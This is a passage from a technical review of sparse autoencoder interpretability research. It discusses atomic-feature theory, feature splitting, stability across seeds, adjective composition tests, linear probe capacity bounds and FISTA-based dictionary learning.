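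The examples are also ambiguous. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", and the new SAE had one for "too hot" and one for "me too". One latent for "let" became three, and in Gemma one latent for "cookies" became separate latents for food and for web browsers. Levinson interprets these splits as separating blended concepts. But if the network represents the word "cookies" in one direction and the topic of baking in another, the new latent for baked cookies would be a mixture of the two, and the old latent for the word would have been closer to elementary. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how the model represents the word.

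### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues start from an assumption about the network and work out what SAEs should then learn. Their postulate is a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. It assumes a fixed set of $M$ directions such that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ of them, with no negative strengths. It also requires that no small group of directions can nearly cancel out. If $A$ is the matrix of directions and $v$ is any list of strengths, positive or negative, with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, then

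$$\lVert Av \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. Two different lists of $K$ features differ in at most $2K$ places, so under this condition they can never produce the same activation.

Peng and colleagues' first theorem states that such a dictionary is essentially unique. It assumes that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with enough variety in strength. Any other dictionary that meets the same condition and rebuilds every activation exactly must then use at least $K$ directions for some activation. If it has the same number of directions as the original and never uses more than $K$ at once, it is the same dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer directions, it needs at least $2K$ of them for some activation. They therefore call the original features atomic. The theorem doesn't show that networks have such features, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge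 that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

The second theorem, called the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. It applies to SAEs that have the right number of active latents and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. These SAEs recover the most common features in their training data, and larger ones recover more features. They are certain to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features beyond the $m$ most common, where $m$ is the number of latents. The proof assumes that any two features sometimes occur apart, since no method could separate two that always occur together.

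If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of size $m$ will recover only on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ features, or roughly 64 when $m = 4{,}096$. In simulations with known features, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an analogy. Someone with a very limited vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could use the single word "sidewalktree", which would save a word in their dictionary and a word in each description. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second invented word and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". They would then do better with "tree" and "sidewalk". An SAE has the same problem because it cannot subtract one latent from another.

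This argument works when the dictionary has no spare latents. With a third slot, the speaker could keep "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", like the SAE with latents along $a$, $b$ and $m = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ in the earlier worked example. The atomic theory excludes that dictionary by definition because three of its directions are linearly dependent ($a + b - \sqrt{2}\,m = 0$), but ordinary SAE training allows it. The theory also scores dictionaries only on reconstruction error with at most $K$ active latents, so using fewer than $K$ doesn't improve the score. An L1 penalty, by contrast, lowers the loss whenever total activation falls.

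A third theorem extends the result to concepts that imply other concepts, as "cat" implies "pet". Under its assumptions, a large enough SAE has one latent that fires for the parent and one for each child. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, but the two results make different assumptions about how strongly the concepts are present. Absorption requires the parent's latent to fire more weakly when the child is present. If the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent, the parent's latent would need a negative strength, and the reconstruction would suffer. Peng and colleagues assume that this happens. Whether it happens in language models is an empirical question.

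### Tests on two embedding models

To test these predictions, Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, usually so that a search engine can compare texts. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings. The number of active latents per embedding rose with SAE size, from 32 to 128.

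The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE will have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had matches in all five larger SAEs, and they call these latents persistent. When they matched latents by when they fire instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

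They then changed the number of active latents in three of the smaller SAEs to 128 and kept the larger SAEs the same. For Gemini, they also trained a second copy of each from a different random starting point.

| Latents | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) | Persistent with 128 active (Gemini) | Persistent with 128 active (Nemotron) | Matches between two random starts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
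| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The figure of about 70% is the highest of the three sizes. At 32,768 latents, almost half of the directions differ between two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization. This fits poorly with the idea of a fixed set of units, but the theory allows it because it guarantees recovery of only the common features. As the theory would suggest, persistent latents tended to be the ones that fire most often.

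The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data should share latents. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of the data and compared them in pairs. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched, compared with at most 15% of the data's principal components (median 1%). The SAEs therefore depend less on the data than principal components do. But most pairs share training data, since one of the five mixtures contains all the others, so not every match comes from separate texts.

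The third prediction is that larger dictionaries will recover parent concepts lost to splitting. The researchers tested this with word prefixes, cities in countries and continents, and the classification of species. For each category, they found the single latent that best identified its members. On average, identification was best in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of the three hierarchies.

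As predicted, the share of words starting with "a" that a single latent covered fell and then recovered as the dictionary grew. With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on all the "ah" words but only 24% of "ab" words and 34% of "ap" words, because other latents fired on the rest instead. With 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" fired on at least 93% of each group.

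However, the number of active latents had risen from 32 to 128 over the same range. When Peng and colleagues also gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that tight limits on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that SAEs mix features when they are too sparse. It also means the return of "a" is not good evidence for the effect of size alone.

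### Mixtures as molecules

Peng and colleagues call a learned direction that mixes several atomic features a molecule. For example, one latent in their 4,096-latent Gemini SAE fires on mathematical transforms, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They rebuilt its direction from the latents of the 131,072-latent SAE, which they used as stand-ins for atoms. A latent for "transform" contributed the most, and latents for the films, change in general and electrical transformers contributed smaller amounts.

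They explain splitting with a family of three features: "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one latent learns a blend of all three, which fires on every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. If every feature has a strength of 1, though, the third latent brings no benefit, because two latents already reconstruct every cat and dog exactly with one active latent per animal, while the three separate latents need two active latents. The third latent helps only when the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, because a fixed blend then has the wrong proportions. The theorem for parents and children assumes such variation.

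Leask and colleagues rebuilt the latents of a large SAE from a smaller set and concluded that the large SAE's latents are compounds, whereas Peng and colleagues rebuilt the latents of a small SAE from a larger set and concluded that the small SAE's are. Both results show that the directions in one dictionary are approximately sparse sums of directions in another, which is not enough to determine which dictionary is more basic.

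The number of active latents might explain the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had about 35 to 44 active latents at every size, so the larger ones could represent more within the same limit by learning combinations of concepts. According to the atomic theory, these SAEs are too sparse, and so are the SAEs of up to 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One could test this by repeating the meta-SAE experiment on GPT-2 with several times as many active latents. However, the theory is hard to refute if every mixed latent can be attributed to the wrong sparsity and there is no independent way to find the right one. Peng and colleagues describe finding the right sparsity as an important practical problem.

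### Stability in a language model

Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test of the theory. Their results on embeddings may not carry over, because an embedding sums up a whole text rather than a single token.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, identical except for their random starting points. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 of them active at a time. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match, again at a similarity of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. When they repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group collapsed, so the stable latents reflect something the model learned.

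The unstable latents are mostly minor. They fire less often than stable ones and often respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Longer training reduced their share only to about 8%.

Increasing the number of active latents did not make SAEs agree more. In TopK SAEs, going from 32 to 80 active latents raised the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12% and lowered the share of stable ones from 62% to 50%. A similar increase made little difference in JumpReLU SAEs. If SAEs learn mixtures because they are too sparse, one might expect them to agree more when more latents can be active. These results don't support the atomic theory, but they don't refute it either, because GPT-2 may need far more than 80 active latents.

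Some latents may be unstable for a geometric reason. As a group, the unstable latents occupy nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace in every SAE, but each SAE picks different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Any three directions in a plane can cancel out with suitable weights, so these 20 features violate the condition in Peng and colleagues' postulate. Where a real network stores features in this way, the theory would not apply.

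A latent can also be stable without being elementary. SAEs trained from different random starts may all learn the same mixture if they have the same incentive to merge two concepts. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable, although that penalty directly rewards merging. At 62 active latents, 81% of their latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable. Stable latents were also more likely to be composite: the word "phrase" appeared in 32% of their descriptions, compared with 4% for unstable latents. Persistence across dictionary sizes is better evidence that a latent is elementary than agreement between random starts, because the incentive to merge changes with size.

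### A headline without a winner

Even a perfect list of atoms might not include relations. Peng and colleagues illustrate their postulate with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". They list what one should be able to read from its embedding: that it is about tennis, mentions Novak Djokovic, mentions Rafael Nadal, and describes a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. The list doesn't include who won, so it would be the same if Nadal had overwhelmed Djokovic.

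The theory allows a feature for the winner. If the two headlines have different embeddings, the postulate implies that at least one feature differs in presence or strength. That feature could be "Djokovic as winner", which would be as atomic as "tennis" by the theorem's standard. But it would make the uniqueness theorem harder to apply, because the theorem requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, and "Djokovic as winner" and "Nadal as winner" rarely describe the same match. None of the three tests measures whether the order of two names changes the active latents. The hierarchies come closest, but they only test whether a thing belongs to a category.

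### Atomism and holism about meaning

Philosophers of language have long disputed whether meanings have parts. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks which side SAEs support. Holists hold that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings near each other. SAEs suggest instead that word meanings are built from more basic ones, so that the meaning of "king" is a sum of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". The philosophers Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed a theory of this kind in 1963.

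Fodor later rejected the view that word meanings are made of parts. One of his objections is that if "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else should be a possible meaning on its own. But anything that fits it would already be coloured, so the "coloured" part is redundant. Grindrod adds that giving the parts strengths makes the problem worse, since it is unclear what a king with half as much "royal" would be.

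Grindrod also argues that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that latents are parts of meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be identical. The words could be rebuilt from a smaller set of strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. Latents are better candidates because people can interpret them. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, four latents stand out in one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The "grow" latent carries nearly all of the meaning. A random sample from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B includes latents for salt, roofs and air conditioning, which don't look like parts of other meanings.

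Grindrod concludes that SAEs suggest atomism, the view that each unit has its meaning independently of all the others. Training produces a flat list of directions, and labelling them one by one reveals little about how they relate. Peng and colleagues use "atomic" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe parts from which larger contents are built. Grindrod mentions Leask and colleagues' argument against canonical units but doesn't rely on it, calling it preliminary because it covers "just two SAEs". In fact, it covers ten, on two language models.

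Grindrod does not endorse atomism, and argues that holism can accommodate features. On this version of holism, meaning is a network of similarities that different spaces can represent equally well, and features join words as nodes in the network. The network needs separate, countable nodes, but a space contains infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod replies that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between salt and air conditioning. This is plausible for such distant concepts, but less clear for the unstable latents in GPT-2, where different SAEs divide the same region into different directions and there may be no fact about how many features the region contains.

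## How features behave in modified phrases and unseen combinations

A dictionary can contain a clean latent for "shovel" that does not activate on "shovel" in "yellow shovel". Finding the same latent in many dictionaries does not rule this out, because it does not show how the latent behaves when its concept is combined with another. In 2026, one group tested this by adding adjectives to nouns in real language models, and another by training SAEs on artificial activations that left out certain combinations of features.

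### Adding an adjective

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) starts from the idea that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. If active latents form a bag of features, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents of "shovel" and add those of "yellow".

They built 200 chains of phrases. Each chain begins with a bare noun and adds compatible adjectives (for colour, size, condition and so on) one at a time, up to five, always inside the sentence "This is a …". Let $t_0$ be the bare noun and $t_k$ the phrase with $k$ adjectives. Let $S_\ell(t)$ be the set of latents of the layer-$\ell$ SAE that fire on the noun's own tokens. The lost-latent rate is

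$$R_\ell^{(k)} = \frac{|S_\ell(t_0) \setminus S_\ell(t_k)|}{|S_\ell(t_0)|}$$

The numerator counts the latents that fire on the bare noun but not on the same noun in the longer phrase. If 60 latents fire on "shovel" alone and 42 of them still fire on "shovel" in "yellow shovel", the rate is 18/60, or 30%. Latents that fire on the noun only in the longer phrase do not affect the rate.

Bolik and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents disappeared. With a single adjective, the rate was lowest in early layers and levelled off near 50% in deep ones. Going from one adjective to five added roughly 20 percentage points, and the increase slowed after the second. They also compared each phrase with the phrase one adjective shorter, and found that adding the first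 adjective usually removed the most latents.

TopK SAEs could not have passed this test, because they have a fixed number of active latents per token. If "shovel" already uses all of them, each latent that "yellow" adds must replace one. Eight new latents then mean at least eight lost ones, however good the dictionary is. The GPT-2 SAEs in the study are TopK SAEs, so this limit explains part of their losses. JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs have no such limit, but the ones for Gemma and Mistral lost latents at similar rates.

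Bolik and colleagues also ran the test on synthetic activations, where they knew the true features. They built the activations in 50 dimensions from up to 100 nearly perpendicular features, each present a fifth of the time at strength 1, and trained ReLU SAEs on 15 million of them. Then they gave each SAE one feature alone, another feature alone, and the sum of the two. If the SAE represented the sum as a perfect bag of features, the latents active on it would be exactly those active on either feature alone. The overlap between the actual and expected latents mostly scored between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and wide SAEs did best. Narrow SAEs dropped some expected latents, which the researchers attribute to feature hedging. Wide SAEs also passed the test in 1,000 dimensions, and when the feature directions came from a real Gemma SAE.

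This shows that the SAE architecture doesn't make the losses inevitable. It is weaker evidence that SAEs get combinations right, because an SAE whose latents all fired on everything would score perfectly. The largest toy model had 5,000 features, each active a fifth of the time, so about 1,000 were active at once in 1,000 dimensions. Sparse recovery can't work with activations that dense, yet SAEs passed there too, some with fewer latents than features.

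In real models, the combination of active latents carries meaning. When Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 text snippets by shared latents, the groups often had a clear theme, such as political conferences. But the latent sets were no better than the raw activations at recovering human categories such as "bird". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-2's best layer scored 0.22 with latent sets and 0.30 with plain cosine similarity. Llama's scores were 0.30 and 0.43. The Gemma models showed little difference between the two methods.

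### Where the lost latents went

A latent that disappears at one layer may have been active at an earlier one. To test this, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE for the layer where a latent disappeared and ran it on the residual stream of every earlier layer for the same phrase. In Gemma 3 270M, few of the latents lost in early layers had been active before that point. The share that had been active earlier rose to about 60% for latents lost in the middle layers and then fell again. It peaked between roughly 50% and 80% in the other Gemma models and GPT-2, stayed near 40% throughout in Llama, and reached about 80% in Mistral, which has SAEs for only a few layers. In the Gemma models, these latents had usually been active on the noun itself, not only on another word of the phrase.

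So the model often did represent something along that latent's direction in earlier layers, but no longer did by the layer where the latent was missing. This check is rough, because an SAE trained on one layer may not give sensible readings on another, and it leaves a large share of the missing latents unexplained.

The researchers then measured how far below firing the lost latents were, using each latent's pre-activation (its value before $\sigma$). A strongly negative value would mean that the activation now points away from the latent, as if something were suppressing it, while a value near zero means only that the activation no longer points much along it. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. Mistral was the clear exception, with almost all of them negative, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

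For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" includes any value up to the latent's own threshold. A latent that barely clears its threshold on "shovel" and barely misses it on "yellow shovel" therefore counts as lost, just like one that falls from a high value to zero. The lost-latent rate does not weight latents by strength, so an unknown share of the 20–60% may be small changes near the threshold.

### A change in the model or a miss by the SAE

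In the toy model, the activation for a pair of features is the sum of the two by construction. A language model does not add them this way. When it processes "shovel" in the longer phrase, its attention layers bring in information from "yellow", so the activation may differ in many ways from that of "shovel" alone.

Some latents should stop firing when an adjective is added before a noun. For example, a latent that fires on nouns directly after "a" should fire in "a shovel" but not in "a yellow shovel". Its absence from the second phrase is not a flaw in the SAE, and the model still represents the shovel. Latents of this kind would also fit the finding that the first adjective causes the largest loss of latents, because a second adjective does not change whether the noun directly follows the article.

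Other latents may stop firing even though the model still represents their concept, which is a failure of the SAE. The lost-latent rate counts both cases. To separate them, one could train a linear probe for, say, "tool" on many other contexts and apply it to the noun in "yellow shovel". If the probe still detected the concept where the latent did not fire, the SAE would have missed it.

Bolik and colleagues tested two explanations that attribute the losses to the SAE. The first was interference. Since latent directions overlap, adding new ones may push an old latent below its threshold. They took the model's activation for a noun, added a random mixture of up to 2,000 latent directions, scaled to the activation's length, and counted how many of the noun's latents went silent. In the Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights caused losses as large as those in real phrases in some early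 and middle layers, but unlike the real losses, these didn't grow with depth. In the other models, mixtures of either sign silenced many latents. They conclude that interference contributes but does not explain the pattern. If anything, the test probably overstates interference, because one adjective is unlikely to change an activation by an amount equal to its full length.

The other possible cause was absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one. The Gemma SAEs use a training method meant to reduce absorption, but they lost latents much as the other SAEs did. This is evidence against absorption as the main cause, though some absorption may remain in the Gemma SAEs. Lost latents had slightly lower interpretability scores than surviving ones, but the difference was within the error bars.

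### Latents that need their neighbours

The lost-latent rate counts each latent as a separate label that is either present or absent, but some latents don't work that way. In a LessWrong post on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that fire on the same token. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one does. They linked pairs whose ratio exceeded a cut-off, raised the cut-off until no connected group had more than 200 latents, and inspected the remaining groups.

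One group of eight latents in GPT-2 includes one for each day of the week. The eighth fires together with any of the other seven when the token has no space in front of it, so "Friday" at the start of a line activates both the Friday latent and this one. The texts that activate it most make it look like a second "Tuesday" latent, so its role is hard to guess from the latent alone. Months have the same group structure, except that the latent for May is not part of the group.

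In Gemma 2 2B, a group of latents fires on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. One latent is active in every such phrase, another responds to "some of", and a third responds to "all of". Phrases in between activate both the "some of" and "all of" latents. The phrase is something like "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger, and something like "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. The relative strengths distinguish these two phrases, so a method that records only which latents are active would treat them as the same.

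These examples are evidence that SAEs can learn reusable parts, which the toy experiments on colours and shapes had made doubtful. However, Clarke and colleagues found them through a selective search and by inspecting activations, without intervening on the model. Most latents in the groups also remained interpretable on their own. The groups in Gemma were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2.

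The groups shrank as dictionaries grew. This may be progress towards independent features, but Clarke and colleagues point out that latents could also fire together less often because they have merged. A small SAE might have one latent for "red" and one for "circle", while a larger one has room for a "red circle" latent, and the training objective rewards this merging. Tighter sparsity seems to have the same effect, since in the same Gemma layer an SAE with about 22 active latents per token split the quantity phrases into more distinct categories than one with about 80. A low rate of co-occurrence is therefore poor evidence that latents are elementary.

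### Stored linearly, but hard to read linearly

The adjective test left open whether the model or the SAE changed. Artificial activations remove that doubt, but theory suggests problems even there, because the linear representation hypothesis describes how a network stores features and does not imply that a linear probe can read them back.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define the two properties separately. They call the hypothesis itself linear representation. Features are linearly accessible if each one also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activation $x$ is close to the feature's strength $a_i$,

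$$|\langle b_i, x\rangle - a_i| < \varepsilon$$

for every input with at most $k$ active features. The probe vector need not equal $v_i$. It only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors.

When $k$ of $m$ possible features are active, nonlinear methods can recover them from on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. This result comes from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ dimensions, and that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough. In the worst case, the interference from all $k$ active features has the same sign and adds up to $k$ times the overlap between two vectors, so each overlap must be smaller than $\varepsilon/k$ to keep the total below $\varepsilon$. Overlaps between random directions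 shrink only as one over the square root of the dimension, so the number of dimensions needed grows with $k^2$ rather than $k$.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

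The figures of 920 and 20,000 are rough because both set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. In the team's simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was closer to 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The theorem behind the 20,000 also holds only when the allowed error $\varepsilon$ is greater than $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 2.2 in this example. Feature strengths run from −1 to 1, so a probe that always answered zero would have an error of at most 1. Strictly speaking, the lower bound therefore does not cover this example, although the gap between $k$ and $k^2$ is real when features are sparser.

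The worst case may also be rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, assumes random feature directions and asks how often linear reading fails for a given set of active features. Interference then has mixed signs and mostly cancels, so that the number of dimensions needed grows with $k$ and not $k^2$. Without noise, an error below $\varepsilon$ on every feature has probability at least $1-\delta$ when

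$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

For the same million concepts, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives about 15,000 dimensions, which is not much of an improvement. But this guarantee is conservative, and a direct estimate is more favorable. In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two random unit vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64. With 100 features active at strength 1, the interference on any reading has a standard deviation of about 10/64, or 0.16. If a probe counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.7, about four of the million absent features will pass and about three of the 100 present ones will be missed, which is a usable result. Weak features are harder to detect. Detecting a feature at strength 0.3 even half the time would require lowering the cut-off to 0.3, and about 27,000 absent features would then pass too.

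This matters for SAEs because an SAE encoder is a set of linear probes with an offset and an activation function, and Garg and colleagues show that these two additions do not significantly increase the number of features a probe can handle. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) had already proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder of this form cannot achieve the best possible recovery, even where compressed sensing makes exact recovery possible.

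### Leaving out one combination

Vompa's estimate holds for a probe that uses the true feature directions. Whether a combination is new makes no difference to such a probe, but it does affect a probe or an SAE that learns from examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show why with three features in a plane.

Put $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ at 120 degrees to one another, with $v_1$ twice as long as the other two. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the task is to tell whether $a_1$ is above 0.5. Any point in the plane is a combination of $v_1$ and $v_2$, and in those terms $v_3 = -\tfrac12 v_1 - v_2$. A linear probe that reads the $v_1$ part therefore gets

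$$r(x) = a_1 - \tfrac12 a_3$$

In training, at least one of the two terms is always zero, so the rule "$r$ is above 0.5" makes no mistakes. On the held-out pair, feature 3 lowers $r$, and the probe misses feature 1 whenever $a_1$ lies between 0.5 and $0.5 + a_3/2$. This happens in a quarter of all cases, or half of those where $a_1$ is above 0.5. The activation still contains the answer, because no two pairs of features produce the same point and a nonlinear method can therefore work out which pair is present.

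An SAE is nonlinear, but it made a version of this mistake in a similar three-feature example, where it assigned the held-out points to combinations from its training data. Adding a layer to the encoder made recovery of the training combinations nearly perfect, but the SAE still got the held-out combination completely wrong.

The larger experiments use the same design with 50 to 10,000 features, usually ten of them active at a time. In training, feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list, while the other features can appear in any combination. In the test, feature 1 appears only with features from the second half. The SAE has therefore seen every feature many times, but it has not seen feature 1 in these combinations.

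Instead of using an encoder, one can keep the dictionary fixed and search, for each activation separately, for the latent strengths that minimise the kind of loss used to train an L1 SAE. FISTA, a standard algorithm for this search, starts with all strengths at zero. Each round adjusts the strengths to reduce the difference between the reconstruction and the activation, then shrinks them all slightly, which sets the small ones to zero. The strengths settle after about 100 rounds. If two latents could both explain part of the activation, later rounds can adjust how much each contributes, whereas an SAE encoder sets all strengths in a single pass. FISTA also uses nothing learned from training data except the dictionary, so it has no learned bias about which features occur together.

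With the true dictionary, FISTA solved the problem at every size. A simple classifier trained on its output detected whether feature 1 was above 0.5 in about 97% of held-out cases. On unseen combinations, the average correlation between each true feature and its best-matching latent was at least 0.83. Superposition itself therefore doesn't cause the other methods' failures.

### Encoder or dictionary

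Because the true dictionary is unknown in practice, Barin-Pacela and colleagues also let FISTA learn its own, alternating between solving for the feature strengths and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, this beat a linear probe on unseen combinations, at 92% against 83%. With 10,000 features, its recovery score fell to about 0.3. The drop was about equal on familiar and unfamiliar combinations, which means that the learned dictionary was bad but the method did not depend on which features appeared together. The SAEs had a persistent gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations, and classifiers that used their latents did no better than a probe on the raw activations.

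To test whether an SAE's encoder or its dictionary limits recovery, the researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. Recovery barely improved for most SAEs, so the encoder was not the main problem. Scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output did not help either. The dictionary vectors had about the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, which no method of choosing latent strengths can fix.

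TopK had an advantage at small scale. With 100 features, its latent directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its dictionary supported a recovery score of about 0.87 on unseen combinations. The encoder was the weak part, since only about half of the latents it activated matched features that were present. With 5,000 features, the advantage was gone. TopK activated the right number of latents, about ten, but nearly all of them were wrong.

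The conclusion that dictionaries are the bottleneck thus holds for most but not all of the SAEs in the study, and it may depend on how little data they had. Most runs used 5,000 training activations and the largest used 100,000. Going from 100 to 100,000 barely helped the TopK and ReLU SAEs and made JumpReLU worse, whereas FISTA's own dictionary was nearly perfect after 1,000. But Bolik and colleagues trained their toy SAEs on at least 15 million activations, and SAEs for language models usually see far more than that. The two toy studies also use different tests. One checks whether a sum activates the union of two sets, which can happen even if the SAE has the wrong dictionary, and the other checks whether latents match the true features.

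Dictionary learning with FISTA chooses feature strengths better, but it keeps the L1 penalty, which still creates an incentive to give a frequent pair its own direction.

### Pythia and Gemma

Repeating the experiment on a language model would require text that leaves out known combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does this. Instead, for each of eight collections of text, such as news articles sorted by topic and product reviews sorted by sentiment, they trained a classifier on each method's output and measured its accuracy on new texts of the same kind. The Pythia-70M dictionaries had 2,048 latents, and the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries had 16,384.

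| Model | Probe on raw activations | SAE latents | FISTA with its own dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight collections, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, and the probe on six. Its advantage over the raw activations is under 0.2 points on both models, and on Pythia it is about the size of the reported error. These results show that solving for the strengths one activation at a time is practical with 16,384 latents, but they don't show how any of the methods handles a new combination in real text.

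Vompa tests an intermediate approach, using encoders that refine the latents over several rounds and are trained together with the dictionary. On Qwen3-4B, a language model, replacing the activations with the output of an ordinary TopK SAE raised the prediction loss by 0.10. With an encoder that picked latents one by one, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next, the increase was only 0.04. Vompa's own encoder, which revises all the latents together, was no better than TopK after four rounds and worse after sixteen. Both kinds of encoder helped on an image model. The way an SAE chooses its latents therefore matters in real networks, but the best procedure depends on the network. These figures do not measure performance on unseen combinations.

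### Failure in a plain sum

The activations in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations are weighted sums of feature directions, with no roles, order or binding. This is the bag of features that the linear representation hypothesis describes, yet SAEs trained on these activations still misidentified the features in combinations absent from training. The failure can therefore occur without a relational code. If a latent for "red" fires on "red car" but not on "red trombone", that is not evidence that the model joins colours to objects in some special way. The same caution applies to the shovel example, in which half the latents disappeared.

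Before attributing silent latents to a relational code, one would have to measure how many go silent when the same SAE is given a simple sum. One could estimate a direction for "yellow" from other phrases, add it to the model's activation for "shovel", and count the latents that go silent. Those losses would be due to the SAE. If more latents went silent on the real phrase "yellow shovel", the extra losses would come from something the model does beyond adding. Even the extra losses need not involve a relation between the colour and the shovel, because a latent that fires on nouns directly after "a" would also go silent in "a yellow shovel".

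## Ordered pairs encoded with matrices, and duplicate features

Language models might bind "yellow" and "shovel" with matrices, as $r = Ax + By$, where $x$ and $y$ are the vectors for the two words. The result generally differs from the plain sum $x + y$, although every step is still linear. Wattenberg and Viégas call this scheme additive matrix binding and work out how it would affect an SAE's dictionary.

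A simpler version leaves the first item unchanged and multiplies only the second, which gives $r = x + Ay$.

### A duck and a capybara in four dimensions

In a space with four axes, $e_1$ to $e_4$, let $e_1$ stand for a duck and $e_2$ for a capybara, and let $A$ send $e_1$ to $e_3$ and $e_2$ to $e_4$. In each pair, $x$ is the animal on top and $y$ is the animal underneath.

| Scene | Plain sum, $x + y$ | With the matrix, $x + Ay$ |
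|---|---|---|
| Duck on capybara | $e_1 + e_2 = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ | $e_1 + e_4 = (1, 0, 0, 1)$ |
| Capybara on duck | $e_2 + e_1 = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ | $e_2 + e_3 = (0, 1, 1, 0)$ |

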